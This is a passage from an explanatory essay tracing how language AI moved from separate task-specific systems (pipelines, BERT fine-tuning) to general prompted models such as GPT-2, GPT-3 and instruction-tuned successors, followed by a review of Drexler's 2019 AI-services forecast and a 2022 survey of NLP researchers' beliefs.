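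Both methods were also limited to tasks with a clear score and a quick, easy way to practise. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess because a computer can apply the rules perfectly, but a program cannot practise medicine on millions of patients. AlphaZero is good evidence that, at least for board games, a task does not need its own hand-programmed expertise. It does not challenge the expectation that each task needs its own training, and it did not show a general system beating a specialised one, since the network that beat Stockfish could only play chess.

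### The language-processing pipeline

In the 2000s, programs for analysing language usually worked in stages, with a separate program for each. One sentence from the Wall Street Journal, a common source of test material, reads "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars in the U.S." A typical pipeline would process it as follows:

1. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word with its grammatical type, such as past-tense verb for "sold" and plural noun for "cars".
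2. A parser groups the words into phrases and the phrases into larger units. A simpler program called a chunker finds only the basic phrases, such as "The luxury auto maker".
3. An entity recogniser finds names and says what kind of thing they refer to. Here it marks "U.S." as a place.
4. A role labeller works out who did what to whom. The car maker is the seller, the cars are what it sold, and "last year" is when.

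Most of the best programs for these tasks already learned from sentences that people had labelled, so nobody had to write rules like those of the 1954 translator. But the learning part was usually a simple statistical formula, and researchers chose its inputs, called features. A leading entity recogniser from 2003 used prefixes and suffixes, a long list of known names, and the outputs of a tagger, a chunker and two other entity recognisers. Role labellers used features such as whether the verb was active or passive and the path from a phrase to the verb in the parser's output.

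In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston and colleagues point out that features for one task didn't necessarily suit another, so each new task required new research. They also point out that the best programs for harder tasks had more features, which was discouraging for anyone hoping to move on to problems that required more understanding.

### One design for four language tasks

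Collobert and Weston had published an early version of their alternative in 2008. It replaces the hand-made features with a neural network that learns its own. The network stores 50 adjustable numbers for each of 100,000 words. To label a word, it looks up the numbers for that word and the two words on each side, combines them in a layer of 300 units, and calculates a score for each possible label. Collobert and colleagues used this design for part-of-speech tagging, chunking and entity recognition. Role labelling needed a variant that takes in the whole sentence, because the relevant verb may be far from the word being labelled.

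Trained only on labelled sentences, the networks performed worse than the best comparable systems on all four tasks. Most words appeared too rarely in the labelled data for the networks to learn good numbers for them. For example, the words whose numbers were closest to those for "France" included "persuade" and "faw".

The group's solution was an early form of pretraining. They took 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reuters and trained a network to tell real passages from spoiled ones. It gives a score f to a real passage of eleven words and a score g to the same passage with a random word in the middle. The loss is

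max(0, 1 − f + g),

which is zero once the real passage leads by at least 1. This took about seven weeks. Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany. The group then used the resulting table of numbers as the starting point for each of the task networks.

The table gives accuracy for tagging and F1, as a percentage, for the other tasks. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the program's answers that are right and recall R is the share of the right answers that the program finds.

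| Task | Earlier system | Labelled data only | With pretraining | With some hand-chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.24 | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.29 |
| Chunking | 94.29 | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.32 |
| Entity recognition | 89.31 | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.59 |
| Role labelling | 77.92 | 70.99 | 74.15 | 75.49 |

Pretraining closed most of the gap on the first three tasks. To overtake the earlier systems, the group had to add a few features for each task, such as word endings for tagging and a list of names for entity recognition. Even then, role labelling stayed more than two points behind. Some of the earlier systems in the table were not the best of their time, because the group mostly left out systems that used extra labelled data, including one that had reached 95.23 on chunking.

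The finished software contained separately trained networks. The group had also tried training the tasks together, with one shared table of words, a shared first layer and a separate last layer for each task. This brought little or no improvement. When tagging, chunking and entity recognition shared a network, the chunking score rose from 93.63 to 94.10, and the other two scores hardly changed. Researchers who only wanted higher scores therefore had little reason to combine tasks, but the results also suggest that one small network could do several tasks about as well as separate ones.

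Collobert and colleagues anticipated the objection that language researchers had worked hard to develop good features and had no reason to throw them away. They answered that no single benchmark task covers the goals of the field, so engineering that helps with only one task is of limited value. They admitted that most of their methods were at least ten years old, but computers had become faster since then. They estimated that pretraining begun ten years earlier, on a machine of that time, would only just be finishing.

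### BERT and a fine-tuned copy for each task

The pretraining of 2011 mainly produced good numbers for individual words. In 2018 researchers at Google released BERT, a network in which pretraining set almost all the parameters. BERT is a transformer, a type of network Google researchers had introduced in 2017. At each layer, a transformer recalculates the numbers for every word by mixing in information from other words in the text, with learned weights for how much each one matters. "Bank" can therefore have different numbers in sentences about rivers and loans. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

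Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and training the network to predict them. In the 1954 sentence "The quality of coal is determined by calory content", a model that reads from left to right has only "The quality of" to predict "coal" from. BERT can also use the words that follow, including "calory content", which is a much better clue.

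BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the words or word fragments at random for the network to predict. It replaces 80% of these with a marker that means "hidden", replaces 10% with a random word, and leaves 10% unchanged. It uses this mixture because the marker never appears when people use the model later, so a network trained only on markers would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document.

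Devlin and colleagues tested the value of using context from both sides by training a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data. It scored 77.8 on a question-answering benchmark, while a version that used both sides scored 87.9. OpenAI still kept the left-to-right design, which is a natural way to generate text, for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Researchers adapt BERT to a particular task by adding one output layer and fine-tuning the whole network on labelled examples. If the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the new layer turns the 1,024 numbers that BERT produces at the start of the text into three scores. This requires 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 new parameters. To find the answer to a question in a passage, the new layer scores each word as a possible start or end of the answer, which requires 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new parameters.

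BERT set records on eleven tasks, which impressed many language researchers. Eight of the tasks came from GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding. Two were versions of SQuAD, in which a system finds the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. The second version adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. The eleventh was SWAG, in which a system picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The last row of the table is an additional test.

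| Benchmark | Best earlier result | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average | 75.1 | 82.1 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG (accuracy) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 (one expert), 88.0 (five people) |
| Entity recognition (F1) | 93.1 | 92.8 | – |

The first SQuAD result is above the human score, but it combines seven fine-tuned networks and uses extra training on another set of questions. When unanswerable questions were added, BERT scored six points below people, so the first result doesn't show that it read as well as they do. On entity recognition, BERT scored slightly below the record but above the 89.59 that Collobert's group had reached on the same benchmark, and it didn't use a list of names.

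BERT was especially useful where labelled data was scarce. One GLUE task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, has only 2,500 training examples, and BERT raised the best score on it from 61.7 to 70.1. On a task with 67,000 examples, judging whether a film review is positive, BERT raised the best score from 93.2 to 94.9, though there was less room for improvement.

The tasks shared the architecture, the pretraining data and the starting parameter values for fine-tuning. They also shared most of the computation, which was done in pretraining. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) reports that pretraining took about four days on Google's chips, while Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single unit for each result. For a task with three labels, the new output layer held less than one hundred-thousandth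 of the finished network's parameters.

However, fine-tuning changed all the parameters, so each task needed a separate network. Eleven tasks required eleven networks of 340 million parameters each, or about 3.7 billion in total. Each task also needed its own labelled examples and some of its own training settings. A copy fine-tuned to judge film reviews had no output for marking the answer to a question.

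Some of this separation was probably avoidable. For entity recognition, Devlin and colleagues also tried leaving the smaller version of BERT unchanged and training only a small network on its output. This scored 96.1 on their development data, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning, so at least on this task, the shared parameters already contained nearly all the useful knowledge.

BERT therefore weakened but did not overturn the expectation that each task needs its own training. Most of the learning now happened once, for all tasks, but anyone with a new task still had to collect labelled examples and fine-tune another copy of the model. By February 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning.

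## GPT-2 and GPT-3, models that take their task from a prompt

BERT needed a fine-tuned copy for each task partly because its input did not specify the task. A film review is the same text whether someone wants to classify it, summarise it or translate it. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) did not need separate copies because their input could include a description of the task or a few examples of it.

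### Every task as a question

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) showed that one network could do ten language tasks if each was written as a question. Every example had a context, a question and an answer. For translation, the context was an English sentence and the question was what the sentence would be in German. For film reviews, the context was the review and the question was whether it was positive or negative. The other tasks included summarising news stories, working out what a pronoun refers to and turning a request into a database query.

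The network had no task-specific parts. For each word of an answer, it could copy from the context, copy from the question or choose from a fixed vocabulary. It learned when to do each from the examples alone. With film reviews it usually copied from the question, which contained the words "positive" and "negative". When the researchers replaced these with "happy" and "angry", accuracy fell only slightly, although the network had never trained with those labels.

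McCann and colleagues compared this joint network with ten networks of the same design, each trained on one task. On film reviews, the joint network scored 86.2 and the separate one 88.1. On translation it did much worse, scoring 16.1 against 25.5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. It did better at finding kinds of facts absent from the training examples, scoring 28.0 against 15.6. Its scores on all ten tasks add up to 563, compared with 586 for the separate networks, which together had ten times as many parameters. Training the joint network on question answering alone before mixing in the other tasks raised its total to 572.

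This was a general-purpose system on a small scale, but it still needed labelled examples of every task, including 840,000 for one of them. A user could describe a new task in a question, but the network was unlikely to do it well unless the task resembled one of the ten.

### Adding the task to the probability

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, described the same idea in terms of probability. A task-specific system estimates

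p(output | input),

the probability of each possible output given the input. A translator, for example, gives a probability to each possible French version of an English sentence. A general system has to produce different outputs for the same input, depending on what the user wants, so it needs to estimate

p(output | input, task).

Engineers could build a separate component for each task and switch between them, but they can also write the task in words and put it in the same text as the input. A model that predicts text from left to right then needs no special machinery. It calculates the probability of a text with words s₁ to sₙ as

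p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

Suppose the text is "Translate to French: coal = charbon". The last factor is the probability of "charbon" given "Translate to French: coal =". The output is "charbon", the input is "coal" and the task is "Translate to French", so this factor is already p(output | input, task).

When a text contains a task and its answer, the loss on the whole text includes the loss on the answer. Radford and colleagues concluded that a model with the lowest possible loss on all such texts would also have the lowest possible loss on the answers, even if nobody had marked which words were answers. This is correct, but no real training run reaches the lowest possible loss, and the argument doesn't show how large a model or how much text is needed to get close. In small preliminary experiments, models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with marked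 answers.

The researchers had a practical reason to try it anyway. They likened each labelled dataset to a single training example for a system learning many tasks. Machine learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, so training on many tasks might require as many datasets. The two most ambitious projects at the time had used 10 and 17.

### Translations in ordinary web pages

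Web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks, though nobody wrote them as training data. Radford and colleagues collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. This gave about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The researchers tried to remove pages that were not in English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, or one part in 4,000.

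Some of this French sat next to its English translation. In one passage, a man complains about the word "perfume" and says it sounds better in French, "parfum". Another quotes a politician's sentence in French, then gives the English after the words "which translates as".

A model that has learned nothing about French might give "parfum" a probability of 0.001 at that point, which adds 6.9 to the loss before averaging. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the word adds only 0.69. Training can do this by adjusting the parameters so that "perfume" followed by "in French" makes "parfum" more likely. Similar passages about other words push the same parameters towards a more general ability to translate after a phrase like "in French", which a user can later put in a prompt. Radford and colleagues speculated that a model could learn tasks this way, and tested the idea by giving tasks to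 a model trained only to predict web text.

### GPT-2's results

OpenAI trained models of four sizes and called the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2. Its parameters stayed fixed after pretraining in all the tests below.

GPT-2's most impressive result on a practical task was in reading comprehension. The prompt contained a document, a conversation about it and the start of the next answer. GPT-2 scored 55 F1, which matched or beat three of four comparison systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. People scored 89, and a system based on BERT came close. GPT-2 seemed to use shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

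To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news story. This stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online often write it before a short version of something. The summaries averaged 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, barely better than the 21.0 scored by three sentences picked at random from the story. Without "TL;DR:", the score fell to 15.0, so the cue clearly changed what GPT-2 did. The summaries still weren't good, and often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

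GPT-2 did worse at translation. From English into French it scored 5 BLEU, slightly below a program that replaced each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had removed most of the French from its training data. The prompts included example pairs, so this was a few-shot test in the GPT-3 paper's terms, although the GPT-2 paper groups it with the zero-shot tests.

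GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30% to 50% for systems that could search documents. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the writer of *On the Origin of Species* but gave California as the largest American state. The test was hard for people too. Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, got 14 out of 100 right.

Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able", which seems fair. GPT-2 was good evidence that a model could attempt tasks without separate training for them, but few people would have chosen it for translation. The approach looked promising because the larger models did better on nearly every test. On the factual questions, for instance, the smallest model got less than 1% right, and the largest did better.

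### The design of the GPT-3 study

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether a much larger model would do better. They wanted to avoid fine-tuning partly because collecting labelled examples for every new task is expensive. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples can also learn accidental patterns in them, so its benchmark score may exaggerate how well it does the task. People can usually do a new language task from an instruction or a few examples, and the researchers wanted machines to be as flexible.

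OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 60% came from a filtered collection of web pages, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. This time the researchers kept text in languages other than English, which made up 7% of the words.

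"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested each model zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example to the instruction, which is closest to how people often explain a task to each other. The few-shot prompts contained as many examples as would fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100.

The parameters were the same in all three conditions and for every task. For most multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave each possible answer, adjusted it for the answer's length, and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

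One of their tasks was to recover a word after a program had put a random space or punctuation mark between its letters. A shortened prompt looks like this:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

The model should continue with "reciprocal". GPT-3 got 8% of these words right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Part of the improvement probably comes from the examples making the task clear. The instruction is to unscramble the letters, but they are already in the right order, and one example is enough to show this. The further improvement from one example to 100 is harder to explain this way.

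Examples in the prompt can also replace special programming. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 often predicted a word that could continue the sentence but not end it, so Radford and colleagues added a filter that ruled out common words of this kind. Brown and colleagues instead wrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% with no examples to 86% with them, while the best earlier result was 68%. The same format reduced the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so the ability to use examples depended on the model's size.

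### GPT-3 against fine-tuned systems

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three sets of factual questions, such as which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters, without searching for documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. T5 is a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and the version tested here had extra training for answering questions. RAG is a system that searches Wikipedia before answering.

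| Question set | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | T5, fine-tuned | RAG, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 44.5 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both fine-tuned systems, including the one that could look things up. It trailed them on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, though its Natural Questions score was far above GPT-2's 4.1%. Including examples in the prompt nearly tripled its score on WebQuestions. The examples contained almost none of the facts needed to answer the test questions, so they probably helped by showing what kind of answer to give.

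SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE tests on which BERT had set records, gave a broader comparison. GPT-3's prompts included 32 examples of each task, while BERT had been trained on about 125,000 examples across the tasks. The last column gives the best fine-tuned result at the time, and all the figures are percentages.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
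| Choosing the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Average over all eight tasks | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

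GPT-3 needed only 32 examples per task to beat BERT's average, and fewer than eight on the researchers' development data. But it was also about 500 times larger than BERT, so this is not evidence that a general system beats a specialised one of the same size. The best fine-tuned systems still scored 17 points higher than GPT-3 on average. GPT-3 seriously weakened the expectation that each task needs its own training, but it did much less to weaken the expectation that a specialised system will always perform better.

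The task about word meanings has only two possible answers, so GPT-3's 49.4% is no better than guessing. One question is whether "outfitter" has the same meaning in a sentence about supplying a safari and a sentence about buying boots. The researchers tried several ways of wording the task, and none worked well. GPT-3 was also fairly weak at other tasks that require comparing two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence before it has any information about the second. BERT, which uses context from both sides, doesn't have this problem. However, Google's PaLM, a larger left-to-right model, did better than chance on the word-meaning task in 2022, so the direction of reading cannot be the whole explanation.

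GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at translation. On the same French and English test set, its few-shot scores were 32.6 BLEU into French and 39.2 into English, up from 5 and 11.5. Some of this improvement must come from the foreign-language text kept in its training data, so it doesn't measure the effect of size alone. The best specialised system still scored much higher into French, at 45.6. By the 2025 WMT contest, a prompted general model was in the leading group for most of the languages tested.

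On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic improved suddenly between the two largest models. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, which is hard for them because they take in pieces of words instead of single letters.

### Whether GPT-3 had already seen the answers

GPT-3 trained on so much of the public web that it may have memorised answers to some of the test questions. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove the test material from the training data, but a bug in their software left some of it in, especially in long documents such as books. By the time they found the bug, retraining the model would have cost too much.

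They therefore measured how much the overlap affected GPT-3's scores. They searched the training data for runs of words, usually 8 to 13 long, from each test item, and called an item clean if they found no match. Then they compared GPT-3's score on the clean items with its score on the whole test. If memorised answers had raised the whole-test score, the score on the clean items should be lower.

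On most benchmarks, GPT-3's score hardly changed when the researchers counted only clean items, meaning those with no match in the training data. For TriviaQA, 83% of the items were clean, and GPT-3 scored 71.3% on them and 71.2% overall. Some reading tests had matches for more than 90% of their items, but in every case that the researchers inspected, the training data contained only the passage and not the questions or answers.

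Two results looked more doubtful. On a test of physical common sense called PIQA, the score was 3 points lower on the clean items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the matching items may simply have been easier. The training data contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in the Winograd test of pronouns, though in a different format, and the score on the clean puzzles was about 2 points lower. The researchers marked both results with an asterisk and left out several other benchmarks because nearly all of their text was in the training data.

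This answer to the objection is careful but has gaps. Brown and colleagues admit that the clean items might happen to be easier, which would hide the effect of memorisation. Their search also relied on matching words, so it would have counted a paraphrased test question as clean. Some overlap is legitimate, though. TriviaQA is meant to test knowledge, and a model can only know who painted a picture if its training data contained that information in some form.

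Tasks that the researchers invented are better evidence that GPT-3 did more than reproduce its training data. In one, they defined a made-up verb, "to screeg", as swinging a sword at something, and asked for a sentence that used it. GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed" at each other for several minutes and then went out for ice cream. The phrasing is slightly awkward, but the model formed a past tense for a verb it had almost certainly never seen. The researchers tried only a handful of such words, though they reported every attempt.

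Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one that it learned in pretraining, and thought the answer probably varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach a language, but it may have learned how to use an invented word from the prompt. Researchers have since traced part of this in-context learning to particular circuits inside such models. In either case, nobody had to collect a training set or change the model's parameters for the task, although people had earlier expected both to be necessary.

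### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 was awkward to use because pretraining had taught it to continue text rather than follow requests. When its developers gave it a plausible first sentence for a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. They solved this by putting three complete articles in the prompt, which few users would take the trouble to do. People who then tried to tell its short articles from human ones were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

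Instruction tuning removes most of this work. Developers collect instructions for many different tasks, with a good response to each, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the whole collection. Because the instructions vary so much, the model learns to follow instructions in general, including those for tasks outside the collection. Developers often add a second stage, in which people compare several responses to the same instruction and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI used both stages for its InstructGPT models in early 2022 and for ChatGPT, which it released to the public that November. Users could then ask for a summary without adding "TL;DR:" or any examples.

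Like McCann's earlier experiment, instruction tuning uses labelled examples of many tasks, with each task described in words. But the model has already acquired most of its abilities in pretraining, so a comparatively small collection of examples is enough. Some requests that look zero-shot to a user closely resemble examples the model was trained on in this step. However, the developer does this training once for everyone, and the result is still a single model.

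### Robots, games and video

The same approach works on more than text. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) described Gato, a single transformer that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. In 2015, DeepMind had trained a separate network for each Atari game, but Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with one set of parameters. The researchers converted the data for every task into one long sequence of tokens and trained the network to predict the tokens it would have to produce itself, such as words, button presses or the turning forces for a robot's joints. The preceding tokens determined which kind of output Gato produced.

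Gato showed that a single network could handle tasks as different as conversation and controlling a robot. But it was trained on all 604 of its tasks, so its performance on them is not evidence that it could take on new ones from a prompt, as GPT-3 could. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) points out that Gato learned its control tasks by imitating recorded behaviour. Each of those tasks therefore needed demonstrations first, whereas the 2015 Atari networks had found their own strategies from the score.

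Later work suggests that combining tasks remains difficult for systems that act. *SEAgent* (2025) trained models to operate computer programs. A model trained on several programs at once did worse than models trained on one program each. A general model did better than these specialists only after it was trained on their successful attempts and then trained further on all the programs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes working across varied environments and tasks as a central challenge.

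Video models offer a closer parallel to GPT-3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, Google's video generator. They report that it could separate the objects in a picture, detect edges, edit images and simulate the use of tools, all without explicit training for these tasks. It could also solve some mazes and symmetry puzzles. Computer vision had long used different systems for jobs like separating objects and detecting edges, so a single video generator that does them all would repeat what had happened with language.

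The study shows that these abilities exist in some form, but not that Veo 3 does each task as well as a system built for it. Veo 3 wasn't explicitly trained for these tasks, but its training videos may still have contained useful examples, just as GPT-2's web pages contained translations that nobody had put there on purpose. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that video models are on a path to becoming general-purpose vision models, but this is a forecast. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely explored this kind of reasoning in video models. It also describes a follow-up in medicine, in which video generators outlined organs and other structures in CT scans and predicted later images in a series.

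## What researchers predicted and how they revised it

GPT-3 surprised many language researchers, but it is hard to establish what they had expected because few had published dated predictions. The best records are a long forecast from 2019, a survey from 2022, and interviews conducted between late 2022 and 2025. The forecast is the easiest to compare with events, but it gives only one person's view. The survey records the opinions of hundreds of researchers at one time, mostly without their reasons. The interviews include reasons and experiences, but people who know how things turned out may misremember what they used to think.

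### Drexler's forecast of AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published a month before GPT-2 appeared, Eric Drexler forecast that AI could come to perform almost every task without any one system performing them all. He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent with its own goals keeps improving itself until it surpasses people at everything. He instead expected a growing collection of services, each performing some task for its users. Since building AI systems is also a task, some of these services would develop new ones.

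He called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). "Comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for a machine that can do roughly anything a person can.

Drexler based one of his arguments on the variety of tasks. Driving a car and proving a theorem call for very different abilities. Some abilities are useful in many fields, such as applying physics or knowing what behaviour people will accept, while others matter only in a few. Drexler concluded that no service would need every ability, and that the ability to add new ones was what mattered. He also held that the best way to build broad capabilities was to combine components that each did a well-defined task well. An engineer might, for example, combine separate components for vision, movement planning and language understanding, and later reuse them in a different product.

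He thought this arrangement would be safer as well as more practical. Engineers could test each component separately, and independently built systems could check each other's work. He saw little benefit in putting every ability into one agent, because that would hide the complexity without reducing it.

Drexler argued that developers could limit a system to one task without limiting its knowledge of the world, so he was not forecasting thousands of narrow programs like MYCIN. He used the example of translation, which extensive knowledge of the world can improve. Translation systems already trained on wide-ranging collections of text. A translator of the kind Drexler described might know a great deal about coal mining but use that knowledge only to translate.

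He thought dangerous agents would still be possible in a world with AI services. He expected advanced services to make agents easier to build, and thought somebody would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it.

### The cost of learning everything once

Many readers of the report came away expecting developers to train a separate model for each job, starting with the jobs that are cheapest to automate. Foundation models make this approach look wasteful. Suppose that training a separate system from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. For n tasks, the separate systems cost $n trillion in total, while the general model costs $(999 + n) billion.

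| Tasks automated | A separate system for each | One general model, adapted to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

A separate system and a general model cost the same for one task, but with the general model, the second task costs a thousandth as much as the first. With separate systems, companies would probably automate one job after another over many years, whereas with a general model they might automate very little until it was ready and then a great deal quickly.

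These figures are invented, but real systems already followed a similar pattern before the report came out. Pretraining BERT, for example, took far more computation than fine-tuning it for a new task. The argument is weaker where adaptation is expensive, as it may be for a robot that needs new demonstrations of each job. It also assumes that the general model is useless until it is finished. But GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was more general still, so automation could still be gradual.

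Only a few companies can afford the large initial cost of building the leading models, so many specialised products start from the same few models and may inherit the same faults.

This is a strong objection to training a separate model from scratch for every task, but a weaker one to what Drexler wrote, because he expected developers to reuse components and the translation system he described needed broad knowledge. Specialised systems can also remain worthwhile because large general models are expensive to run. A company that only needs translation may prefer a smaller model made from a large one.

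### Which parts of the forecast held up

By 2023 Drexler had revised his view of how developers would build AI services. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument about the complexity of putting many abilities into one system, though he did not think it was decisive. He still believed the abstract model of services fitted events quite well, because people use prompts and fine-tuning to give general models particular jobs.

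This defence has some merit. When the WMT organisers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate, it provided a translation service, and its ability to also write code made no difference to them. But the defence makes the forecast harder to test. If a general model told to translate counts as a specialised service, it is hard to imagine a successful general model that would count against the forecast.

The least accurate claim was that the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine specialized components. GPT-3 and its successors got most of their breadth from pretraining a single network on varied text. Developers often connect these models to other programs, but the models can do many different tasks without them.

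The claim about broad knowledge was much more accurate, and it helps explain why the claim about components failed. A translator may have to translate text on almost any subject, so developers who train a model on enough text to give it the necessary knowledge have already done much of the work of building a general system.

Drexler's forecast that general abilities need not take the form of an independent agent looked good in 2023, when people mostly used GPT-4 by typing a request and reading the answer. It looks less secure now that companies have turned such models into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By 2023, Drexler himself had recognised that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He was right that developers would use AI to improve AI without needing a system that rewrites itself, for instance by using existing models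 to write training text for new ones.

People who reconsidered the forecast in 2023 disagreed about whether GPT-4 was one system or millions. Many copies ran at once, each in its own conversation, and different prompts could make them behave quite differently. But all the copies had the same parameters, and so the same knowledge and many of the same tendencies. This matters because Drexler's proposal that AI systems should check one another depends on their being independent. If one copy of a model misreads a contract, another copy with the same prompt will probably misread it too. A copy with a different prompt may do better, but a model from another developer is a more independent check.

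### What language researchers believed in 2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which develops programs for handling human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about five months before ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people who had recently written at least two papers for conferences or journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. They were about 5% of the roughly 6,300 people who qualified.

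Respondents rated each of 32 statements as agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, though they could say that they didn't know enough or that the question made no sense. The percentages leave out these answers. Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, by choosing one of five ranges. Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the midpoint of its range, so "20–40%" became 30%.

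| Statement, in short | Agreed (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17 | 47 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88 | 65 |
| Researchers should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 82 | 53 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 51 | 49 |

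The first statement had the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted opinion. Only about one respondent in six believed that scale would be enough, but respondents guessed on average that nearly half of their colleagues did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models gave a misleading impression of what the field thought.

The method may account for part of this gap. People who have no idea what their colleagues think and choose a range at random will guess 50% on average. The guesses about scale varied widely, so some of the 47% probably reflects uncertainty rather than a definite belief that scaling was popular.

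This explanation doesn't work for the statements about linguistics. Half of the respondents agreed that some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure, such as the phrases and word meanings that the older pipelines labelled, and 51% thought that some problems would require strong, expert-designed assumptions built into the system. The average guesses for these statements were at least 12 points too low. Random guesses would have averaged almost exactly the right figures, so respondents do seem to have underestimated how many colleagues shared these views.

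At least a third of respondents must have rejected both the statement about scale and the one about language structure, since 83% rejected the first and 50% rejected the second, ignoring small differences in who answered each question. These people may have expected the answer to come from better learning methods or better ways of defining the problems, so the field did not simply divide into believers in scale and believers in linguistics. Still, 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.

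The sample was skewed. About 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the ACL's members, and 73% worked in universities. More than a third had found the survey through Twitter. Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to agree that a text-only model could understand language, and people who agreed also tended to be more optimistic about scale. A more representative sample might therefore have shown even less support for scaling.

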